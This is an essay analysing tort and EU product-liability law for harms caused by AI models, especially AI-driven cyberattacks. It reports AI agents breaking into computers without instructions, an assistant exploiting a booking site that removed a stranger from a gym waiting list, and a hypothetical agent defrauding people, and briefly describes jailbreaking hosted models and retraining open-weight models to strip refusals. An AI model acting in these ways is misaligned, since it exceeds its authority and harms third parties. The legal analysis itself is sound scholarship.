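Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for harm caused by advanced AI, argues that it will be difficult to hold developers liable for negligence because victims must link the harm to the developer's specific fault. Ramakrishnan's account of the argument uses the example of a model that gives someone dangerous advice. Even if the victim proves that the developer tested the model too little, the victim must also prove that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add safeguards that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this link may be difficult to establish because nobody can trace a harmful output back through the model's parameters to a missing test.

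Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital had prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her side had to show that the excess dose, not just the drug, caused the disease, although very few people had ever taken so much of it.

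Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. On this reasoning, if a developer carelessly leaves out a filter meant to stop strangers from using the model to write exploits, and a stranger does so, a jury could infer that the filter would have prevented it. The developer could still produce evidence that it would not have.

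In other cases, courts require even less proof of causation. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the buyer would have heeded a warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The shipowner had to pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would have found him alive.

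*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is even closer to the problem of missing logs. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could argue that a developer that carelessly fails to log the use of a dangerous model has likewise deprived victims of both a protection and evidence.

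Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide fault and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to make up for weak evidence of causation. He suspects that if courts dropped the fault requirement, they would either consider fault covertly or dismiss more cases for lack of causation, though he calls the second possibility speculative.

This is a good answer to Weil when the fault is a missing safeguard, because the safeguard's purpose shows which attacks it should have prevented. It is weaker when the fault is a missing test, since a test only produces information. Courts could address this by presuming that a developer that had discovered a danger would have corrected it, as a counterpart to the presumption about warnings. Few defendants would want to rebut that presumption before a jury, because they would have to argue that they would have ignored the test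 results.

Judges apply the relaxed rules case by case, and the defendant's identity was not in doubt in either *Zuchowicz* or *Gardner*. The rules are therefore most useful to a claimant who already has a hosted model's logs, and least useful to the victim of an unidentified open-weight model.

### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later event that the law treats as solely responsible for an injury, which frees whoever was at fault earlier from liability. A deliberate crime is a common example, but it doesn't always have this effect. A security firm that leaves a warehouse door unguarded cannot escape liability by blaming a burglar who came through it, because the firm was hired to keep burglars out.

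Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan cites, states this as a general rule. If the likelihood of another person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent, the act does not free the defendant from liability, even if it is criminal. The section is about negligence, but the same reasoning fits a design claim. If a model is defective because it lacks protection against criminals, it would be odd to hold that a criminal's use of it breaks the chain of causation. A claimant who proves that kind of defect has therefore also proved most of what is needed to show that the chain is unbroken.

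Developers can cite *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) in reply. In February 1993 a van bomb exploded under the World Trade Center and killed six people. The bombers had made the main explosive from urea, a fertiliser, and nitric acid. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued companies that made fertiliser ingredients, arguing that additives would have made their products harder to turn into a bomb.

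A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the companies had no duty to guard against a use so remote from the products' purpose, and that the bombers' acts had broken the chain of causation. The materials were not bombs when the companies sold them, and the bombers needed planning and skill to turn them into bombs. The court in *Gaines-Tabb* had also treated the Oklahoma City bombing as an independent crime.

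By contrast, *United States v. Stevens* (2008) supports liability. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after someone mailed letters containing anthrax. His widow alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent others from taking and spreading it. Ramakrishnan cites the case as an example of courts being willing to impose liability when a criminal misuses something dangerous that the defendant failed to secure, at least if the harm is severe and highly foreseeable.

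A cyber-capable model resembles both the fertiliser and the anthrax in some ways. Like fertiliser, it has many lawful uses and a large market. But it can produce a working exploit for a criminal with little skill, so the criminal does far less of the transformation that mattered in *Arcadian*. Foreseeability also favours the claimant, since developers install filters against this use, and the California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

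*Stevens* is a limited precedent, however. It concerned a duty in negligence, and the court had to assume that the widow's allegations were true. It also involved a laboratory that was supposed to keep its anthrax locked up, whereas a developer sells access to its model on purpose. The case is most useful against a developer whose model is stolen or escapes during testing, where product liability is weakest.

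Gun makers have usually won design cases of this kind, though mostly for reasons other than causation. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a shooting on a Long Island commuter train sued the maker of the expanding bullets the gunman used. A federal appeals court held that the bullets were not defective, because causing severe wounds was their function. Calabresi, who later wrote the *Zuchowicz* opinion, dissented. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), by contrast, Maryland's highest court held that makers of cheap, short-barrelled handguns could be liable to the victims of crimes, because such guns were useful mainly to criminals. The state legislature later overturned the decision.

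Congress then protected the gun industry through the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The act allows some design claims, but if someone fired the gun deliberately while committing a crime, it treats that crime as the sole legal cause of the harm. No comparable federal statute protects AI developers. A developer could cite the act as evidence of sensible public policy, but a claimant could reply that Congress would have had little need for the rule if the common law already guaranteed that result.

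The gun cases suggest that a claimant should not argue that a model is defective simply because it can hack, since a court could reject that argument for the reason given in *McCarthy*. A claim that the model lacked a specific safeguard is stronger on defect, and it also identifies the criminal act that the safeguard should have prevented.

### When a user strips out the safeguards

A criminal can get around safeguards by tricking a hosted model with carefully worded requests, or by retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing. The law is likely to treat these differently because someone other than the developer has altered the retrained model. The tricked model is still the product the developer supplied, and its weakness against tricks is a possible defect.

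In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that was safe when sold, even though it knew that customers made such changes. On that approach, it isn't enough for a claimant to show that attackers were bound to remove an open-weight model's refusals.

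The same court was more receptive to the claim in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard. There was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift for use without the guard, so removing it did not necessarily defeat the claim. Developers often publish open-weight models so that other people can adapt them, so these models are closer to the forklift than to the moulding machine. But permission to adapt a model does not include permission to remove its refusals, and a licence that forbids removing them would help the developer.

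The European rules on substantial modification raise the same issue. Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive, as reproduced by Lexaris, treats someone as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. A company that sells a model after removing its refusals would fit this description, but a criminal who alters a private copy might not, because supply and putting into service both require a commercial activity.

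Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a change is not substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in the original risk assessment. A developer that recorded there that the model's refusals would likely be removed would therefore find it harder to rely on this rule. Article 4 also defines a manufacturer's control to include changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, so a broad licence to modify the model might extend the developer's control past the point of download. A claimant could argue that general permission to retrain a model amounts to consent to every harmful change, but it's doubtful that courts would agree.

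The original developer can escape liability under Article 11 by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the model reached the market. A claimant would answer that the model was already defective at release because anyone could easily remove its refusals.

### California's ban on blaming the model

When an agent breaks into a system without instructions, there is no human criminal to blame, and California law does not let the developer blame the agent. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill creating this section became law in October 2025. The section took effect on 1 January 2026.

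The rule may not change outcomes much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had won with this argument. It described a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters of the bill said it clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be.

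Two business groups opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that other people were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

This narrowness matters because a defendant can easily recast an argument about autonomy as one about foreseeability. OpenAI cannot avoid liability by arguing that its agents acted by themselves, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of agents coordinating an attack. The California Attorney General has already disputed this, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The warnings that OpenAI's staff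 saw in May and June would be important evidence for the state.

The statute also doesn't relieve a claimant of proving a defect, carelessness or whatever else the claim requires. LASST's complaint relies on the section, Constantin reported, and also alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers. Preventing OpenAI from blaming its agents does not prove what its employees knew. LASST's founder told Lotz that the suit seeks legal mechanisms to tie such harms to a responsible person or company. OpenAI might also argue that the section does not apply, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents broke into someone else's computers. LASST would answer that the diversion of its staff and money harmed it.

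If California law applied to the Australian gym case, the developer, the platform and the user could all fall under the section. They could blame one another, but not the assistant. Under a separate California rule, defendants who share responsibility for an injury may each have to pay all of the claimant's economic losses, but only their own share of losses such as distress. A developer found partly at fault for an attack might therefore have to pay most of the damages if the hacker disappears. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

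### Evidence and presumptions in the European Union

Under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in a form that is easy to understand. For a hosted model, the defendant could have to turn millions of log entries into a readable history of an attack.

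The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. Article 9 applies only between the parties to a case, so national law determines whether a victim can get logs from a cloud provider that is not a defendant. Article 9 also doesn't help a victim who doesn't know which developer to sue.

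The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 contains several presumptions that make this easier. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

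The rule on safety requirements also covers a product that cannot keep the logs the law requires. However, the AI Act's main logging duty applies to systems it classes as high-risk, so a general-purpose model could lack logs without breaching that duty. The rule on obvious malfunctions suits an agent that breaks into a website while doing a task for a user. It is much less useful when a criminal directs the attack, because recital 46 describes foreseeable use in terms of lawful and readily predictable behaviour.

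Under Article 10, the court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. According to Recital 47, courts should judge what is typical primarily from similar cases. There are hardly any such cases for AI models yet, so the presumption will become more useful as judgments accumulate.

The most important presumption for AI claims applies when a claimant has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, or the link, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works internally or prove that the difficulty exists. This is a substantial change in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree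 of certainty. The presumption answers much of Weil's concern about opacity, although the developer can rebut it, like all the others.

The directive helps victims less when the open-weight model used in the attack is unidentified. The victim could argue that an anonymous attacker creates excessive difficulty, since technical complexity is only the directive's main example. But the victim must still show that the defendant's model was a likely cause, which is hard when three models are equally plausible.

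Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if a defect also helped cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability in a product. That example involves an attack on the defective product, but Article 13 is not limited to such attacks, so it should also cover a criminal who uses a defective model against someone else. The developer could still argue that the defect did not contribute at all, for instance because the attacker would have succeeded with a safer model.

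A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, and the recital gives the example of failing to install updates. This could matter in many claims, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited in this autumn's attacks were new, so a developer could often argue that the victim had time to fix them. That argument is fairer against a company with a security team than against a person whose home computer runs old software.

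## Which losses from a cyberattack can be recovered

A hacking victim who proves that a defective model caused the attack may still recover very little. Product liability covers injuries and damaged property, but a cyberattack mostly costs its victims money. Hugging Face, for example, had to rebuild machines and bring in forensic specialists. Victims of ransomware, in which criminals lock or delete an organisation's data and demand payment for its return, may also pay a ransom and lose weeks of business.

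### The economic loss rule

Under section 21 of the Restatement (Third), a claimant can recover financial loss only if it results from

- harm to the claimant's own person
- harm to another person that interferes with an interest of the claimant's that tort law protects
- harm to the claimant's property, other than the defective product itself.

Lawyers call the exclusion of all other financial loss the economic loss rule. In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth (2015) gives the example of a toaster. If it explodes, anyone it injures can sue the seller in tort, but if it just won't toast, the owner has to rely on contract law.

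Courts can apply the economic loss rule strictly, as the Tennessee Supreme Court did in *Lincoln General Insurance Company v. Detroit Diesel Corporation* (2009). A bus had caught fire, allegedly because of an engine defect, and the fire damaged nothing else. The bus owner's insurer paid $405,250 and sued the manufacturers, but the court held that it had no tort claim, even if the defect was dangerous. The court followed the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *East River* (1986) that a buyer can negotiate a warranty and insure against a breakdown, while tort claims for purely financial loss could expose a manufacturer to liability with no clear limit.

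The point about warranties doesn't apply to a hospital that never dealt with the developer, but courts apply a similar rule to strangers. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), which Ramakrishnan cites, a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had hired the boat could not recover for the delay. The Texas Supreme Court has explained that the rule provides "a more definite limitation on liability than foreseeability can". That reason applies to hacking, because one attack can cause foreseeable losses to very many people. Farnsworth notes that courts draw the rule's boundaries differently from state to state, so a victim might recover in one state but not in another.

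### Intrusions that damage nothing

A break-in can leave a computer working as before. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (California Supreme Court, 2003), Intel sued a former employee who had sent six emails criticising the company, each to thousands of staff addresses. The claim was trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. Intel pointed to the time employees had spent reading the messages and trying to block them. The court held that the lost time was not an injury to Intel's computers, which had worked normally.

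In *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022), the California Court of Appeal rejected the argument that hacking should be treated differently from Hamidi's conduct because Hamidi had not broken through any security. Two investigators working for insurers had allegedly exploited a website flaw almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files. The plaintiffs conceded that the system still worked and their files were intact, and the court upheld the dismissal of their trespass claim.

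Neither case involved product liability, but a developer would cite both to argue that copying a database does not damage property. That argument is a serious problem for a claim like Hugging Face's, since the agents mainly ran code and took data. The company's best reply would be that it had to rebuild machines it could no longer trust. *Hamidi* gives this reply some support, because the court approved earlier cases in which spam had used up a network's disk space and processing power. It is unclear whether rebuilding a machine as a precaution counts as damage to it.

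### Whether lost data is property

A victim whose data is deleted has a better argument. Calvary Design Team lost all its cloud data and paid a $4 million ransom to get it back, according to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*. It sued a consultant and a storage company. In a February ruling excerpted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026), a trial judge held that a complete loss of data was "sufficiently tangible to qualify as property damage", even though the loss was temporary, so Calvary could sue in negligence to recover the ransom. The judge distinguished cases about leaked customer data because the owners in those cases still had their data.

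The ruling is a weak precedent because it came early in the case and neither defendant disputed that data is property. New Hampshire's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in 2020 in *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC*, according to Justia's summary. An engineering firm lost valuable test data because its IT contractor had not backed it up properly, and the court held that the economic loss rule barred the negligence claim. If anything, that firm's loss was worse than Calvary's, since it never got the data back.

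Claimants do even worse when the attack hits someone else's system. White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation* describes a car dealership that closed for an extended period after an attack on its software supplier. Its insurer paid for the lost business and sued the supplier. In 2025 a federal court dismissed the insurer's tort claims and allowed only its contract claim. The same year, a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed a negligence claim by health care workers who had gone unpaid during a payroll outage, according to Mealey's *Dismissal Partially Granted In Class Row With Software Company Over Cloud Outage* (2025). A victim of an AI-driven attack who had merely depended on the hacked system would probably also lose a tort claim against the AI's developer, and would have no contract with the developer to sue under.

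Consumers also lose data. In *Riordan et al v. Western Digital Corporation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), hackers had wiped the plaintiffs' external hard drives. One man lost hundreds of thousands of family photos and videos, and another received quotes of $1,200 to about $2,400 for a recovery attempt that was unlikely to work. The judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims over the deleted data but not over possible future identity theft, since they had no evidence that anyone had stolen the data. The manufacturer did not dispute that losing the files was an injury, so the order doesn't settle whether family photos are property under the economic loss rule.

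Developers may also cite insurance cases. The Ohio Supreme Court held that a ransomware attack on a company's software caused no physical loss or damage under the company's policy (Tatum, *Ohio Supreme Court Insurance Policy Does Not Cover Ransomware Attack on Software*, 2023). Home Depot's insurer likewise refused to treat lost data as "tangible property", and the trial court ruled for the insurer (PropertyCasualty360, *No CGL Coverage for Cyber Attack Loss*, 2025). But another court found that a policy covered the replacement of a computer system after a ransomware attack (Carlton Fields, *Ransomware Attack Replacement Costs Are Covered Direct Physical Loss or Damage*). These decisions depend on each policy's wording, and Home Depot's also expressly excluded data losses. Section 21 refers only to "property", without requiring it to be tangible or the damage to be physical.

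### Articles 5 and 6 of the Product Liability Directive

EU law addresses data losses directly, but it also limits who can claim. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), only natural persons have a right to compensation, so companies, hospitals and town councils cannot claim for their own losses. An insurer that has paid an injured person's costs can take over that person's claim. An insurer that has paid for a hospital's own losses cannot, because the hospital has no claim to take over.

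Article 6 covers

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Under recital 21, psychological harm must affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses after a cancelled operation could qualify, but ordinary worry about a leaked file would not.

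Claimants can recover for damaged property unless it was used exclusively for work, but recital 22 rules out compensation for data with any professional use. If an attack destroys a phone that a doctor uses both at home and at work, the doctor can claim for the phone and for lost holiday photos, but not for a contact list that includes colleagues. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have covered such mixed-use data, so descriptions of the law based on that draft are out of date.

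The new directive sets no minimum claim, and its recital 56 rules out financial ceilings. Its 1985 predecessor excluded the first €500 of property damage and let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at no less than €70 million.

A victim who proves one of the listed kinds of damage can recover all the material losses it caused, such as medical bills or lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. For data, the claim includes the cost of restoring the files, but a victim who can restore them from a backup at no cost may have no material loss to claim. Purely financial loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. People whose data leaks may have a separate claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, but that claim is against an organisation responsible for handling the data, which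 will often be the hacked organisation and not the model's developer.

### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal uses a defective model to attack a private hospital. The attack injures a patient by delaying her treatment. It also ruins a scanner by shutting off its cooling, and erases the hospital's records. The hospital pays a ransom for the criminal's copy of the records, but the copy is incomplete, so it also pays to recreate the rest. It loses a month's revenue. The attack spreads through the guest network to the patient's laptop and wipes her files.

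The amounts below are invented, and the revenue figure is net of expenses the hospital saved. The table assumes that each claimant has proved defect and causation, and that the new directive applies in Europe.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under American product liability? | Recoverable under the EU directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Ruined scanner | $1 million | Yes | No |
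| Recreating erased records | $1 million | Only if data counts as property | No |
| Ransom | $3 million | Only if data counts as property | No |
| Month's revenue | $10 million | In part | No |
| Patient's own files | $2,000 | Only if data counts as property | Yes, except files she used for work |

The lost revenue is the hardest item under American law, because the hospital can recover only the part that resulted from damage to its property. Suppose it lost $2 million because it had no scanner, $5 million because it had no records, and the other $3 million because it switched off undamaged computers as a precaution.

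The hospital's own losses total $15 million. If data is not property, the hospital recovers $3 million, for the scanner and the scans it could not perform. If a court follows the *Calvary* ruling and applies section 21 to all losses that resulted from the lost records, the hospital recovers $12 million. The $3 million from the precautionary shutdown is purely financial loss in both cases, so the hospital cannot recover it. A hospital that reacts quickly to an intrusion could therefore recover less of its loss than one that waits until the attackers have destroyed something.

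In Europe, the hospital recovers nothing under the directive because it is not a natural person. It would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place and which varies by country. French fault liability can cover purely financial loss, while Germany's general negligence rule covers only harm to property and other specific rights. The patient is in a stronger position under the directive, particularly over her files, because she doesn't have to persuade a court that data is property.

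### A proposed duty to prevent financial loss

Ramakrishnan thinks American negligence law should cover more of the financial losses that AI agents cause. He imagines a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Under current law, the developer would owe the stranger nothing, no matter how carelessly it had tested the model.

He proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. The duty would be in negligence, so a victim would still have to prove carelessness. It would not change what a claimant can recover for a design defect.

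Ramakrishnan gives several reasons. Many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, partly for the benefit of potential victims. Courts have created new torts before, for example to protect privacy, when the law lagged behind common moral views. They have also been more willing to compensate financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care. And a developer is more closely connected to its agent's wrongdoing than someone who merely makes another person's crime possible, because the developer created the agent and its tendencies.

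His main precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge objected that this was a textbook case of purely financial loss. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was likely to commit fraud. A court that followed this reasoning would probably want similar warning signs from a model, such as the ones OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

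Ramakrishnan also considers a model that keeps entering someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. Tort law currently offers no remedy, for which he cites *Hamidi*. A court could borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, to define what developers must guard against. But the act doesn't let people sue under it for negligent software design. A developer could argue that Congress has therefore already rejected this kind of liability, although the exclusion applies only to claims under the act.

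The main objection is that liability would have no clear limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make careless accountants liable to a lender that had relied on their audit, because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". To address this concern in fraud cases, Ramakrishnan would start with victims who reasonably relied on the model's statements to them. Reliance can't limit liability for hacking in the same way, because a hack can harm people who never dealt with the model. An attack on the hospital also causes losses for its suppliers and the café across the street, and an attack on widely used software could cause more loss than any developer could pay.

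Courts could answer much of this objection by limiting the duty to the owners and lessees of the computers or data that the model entered, who can also sue under California's computer crime statute. The hospital could then claim the ransom and all its lost revenue, including the $3 million from the precautionary shutdown, but the café could claim nothing. Total liability could still be very large if a model broke into thousands of organisations, though each claimant would be easy to identify.

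Even then, the hospital's claim might depend on how the criminal used the model. If an agent carried out the break-in, it did something that would be a crime if a human hacker did it on the same instructions. If the model only wrote an exploit that the criminal then ran, the developer looks more like the coding teacher in another of Ramakrishnan's examples, whose student later commits online fraud. He thinks lawsuits against such a teacher should be rare.

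## The EU development risks defence and abilities nobody had found

Under the EU's development risks defence, a developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at the relevant time, even if the claimant has proved a defect, a causal link and a recoverable loss. The defence could matter more for AI models than for most products, because a developer may not know everything its model can do.

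### The wording of Article 11

Article 11(1)(e) of the Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) sets out the development risks defence. To rely on it, the developer must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered".

"Objective" means the court asks what science could have revealed, regardless of what the developer knew. "Could be discovered" is a demanding standard, since a defect that nobody had found may still have been discoverable. The developer bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

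The defence in Article 11(1)(e) covers only unknown defects, so a developer that knew its model would write exploits for strangers can't rely on it merely because nobody knew how to prevent this. The developer would have to argue under Article 7 that the public was not entitled to expect a safer model.

Under the article, the two possible times for judging knowledge are when the product reached the market or entered service, and "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The law firm Freshfields explains in Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) that a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

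The directive joins the time of release and the period of control with "or" and does not say which applies. A developer would argue that it only has to prove the defect could not have been discovered on the day of release. But the directive's preamble mentions only the period of control, and this reading would let the developer keep selling a model after the whole industry had learned of the danger. A court should therefore probably require the defect to have stayed undiscoverable until the developer's control ended or the attack happened, whichever came first.

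The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't install it on an attacker's computer, and has no real power over copies that people have already downloaded. The better view is that only knowledge at the time of release counts for those copies, although a claimant might argue that publishing a corrected version amounts to an ability to supply updates.

### Advanced but accessible knowledge

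The leading judgment concerns Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, which contained nearly the same defence but applied it only to the moment when the producer put the product into circulation. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could win by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

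In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice agreed that industry practice is the wrong measure. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research in any field, and the law presumes that the producer knows it. However, that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court dismissed the Commission's case because Britain's wording of the defence did not clearly conflict with this test and the Commission had cited no British judgment that misapplied it. The Court left national courts to decide what "accessible" means.

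Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, thought a European producer should know about a study in an English-language journal but could be excused for missing one that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* points out that anyone can now find and translate a Chinese journal article within seconds, so language and distance are poor excuses today. Secrecy is a better excuse than either, because search engines can't reach a test report on a company's internal server.

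Producers have seldom used the defence. Hansard (1995) records a British minister saying that the government knew of no producer in any member state that had invoked it. Gerhard Wagner, a Berlin law professor who advised the German parliament on its new product liability bill, knows of no producer that has used it successfully in Germany in 40 years. He gives two reasons in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Wagner 2026). German courts don't allow the defence for manufacturing defects, and they judge a design by what was possible at release, so a safety technology that arrives later doesn't make the product defective and the producer doesn't need the defence.

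The first reason could apply to AI developers. Herbosch describes a narrow definition of a model under which training resembles manufacturing. A developer that persuaded a German court to accept that definition might lose the development risks defence for flaws caused by bad training data.

### What member states have chosen

The directive normally forbids countries to give victims more or less protection than it does, but Article 18 makes an exception for this defence. A country that already makes producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may add such a rule only for specific categories of products. It must justify the rule by a public interest, keep it proportionate, and normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

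The national positions in the table come from two law firms' surveys, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) from June and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) from late summer. The German vote came later, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported it in October.

| Country | Position on the defence | Stage |
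|---|---|---|
| Finland | Excludes it | Draft bill |
| Hungary | Keeps it, with limits for medicines | Law adopted in December 2025 |
| Germany | Government bill keeps it, except for genetic engineering products | Parliament voted for the law in October 2026 |
| Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden | Keep it | Draft bills |

Several other countries are late. Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, expect significant delays in France, which took more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. Article 18 lets both countries keep those rules.

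Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Germany want to keep the defence so that insurance prices stay predictable and companies go on innovating. The German insurers' association, GDV, has welcomed this decision. An insurer can't easily price a danger that nobody can yet identify. But without insurance the loss falls on the victim, who is usually less able to bear it and knows even less about the danger.

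Jones Day also warns that different national rules could encourage forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country whose law suits them best. EU rules on applicable law limit this, because they usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. Even so, if one attack injures a patient in Helsinki and another in Berlin, the developer could have a defence against the Berlin patient's claim but not the Helsinki patient's.

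None of these three surveys mentions a country that plans to remove the defence for AI. Germany's exception for genetic engineering would be a useful precedent for doing so. Wagner explains that German law makes liability stricter for genetic engineering because its risks are especially hard to foresee. The same reasoning would fit models whose abilities surprise their developers. Wagner opposes further exceptions. He thinks any rule against the defence should apply to every product, but Article 18 does not let Germany introduce such a rule. A government could answer that AI developers differ from most producers because they control so much of the research that would reveal a defect.

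### A danger known as a type

A developer may know that models can hack without knowing that its own model can. Courts have disagreed about a similar problem with donated blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued in the High Court in London. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period at issue they had no test to identify the infected bags. The court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if the producer can't tell which items carry it. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence in an HIV case in which the donor's infection was too recent for the supplier's test to detect.

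Germany's Federal Court of Justice takes a position closer to the London court's. In its 2009 airbag case, it held that the development risks defence applies only if the general risk of the chosen design was undiscoverable, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone could have found the fault in the particular product.

Under the English and German approach, a developer can't escape liability by saying it did not know its new model could write exploits, since everyone in the industry knows that capable models may be able to. The Dutch approach would not help the developer much either, because all copies of a model are identical and testing one reveals what all of them can do, whereas a blood bank has to test every bag.

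Whether the defence succeeds depends on how broadly the court describes the danger. If it were enough to know that AI models can do harmful things, no AI developer could use the defence. If the court asked whether anyone knew that this assistant would remove a stranger from a gym's waiting list, almost every developer could use it. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the danger was known precisely enough for a competent tester to know what to look for. A tester who knows that agents exploit software flaws to finish their tasks can try an agent on a badly written booking site without having predicted the gym incident.

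### Abilities that appear after release

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, both on its own servers and as a download. In March, researchers publish a way to connect it to a new analysis tool, which lets it break into a common type of hospital software. In June, criminals use both versions to do this.

The defence fails for the hosted version if the court considers the whole period of control, because the danger was public by June. For the downloaded version, the court has to consider what could be known in January. If the analysis tool already existed then, someone could have tried it with the model, and the defence probably fails. If the attack depends on a technique that nobody had invented by January, the defence is strong.

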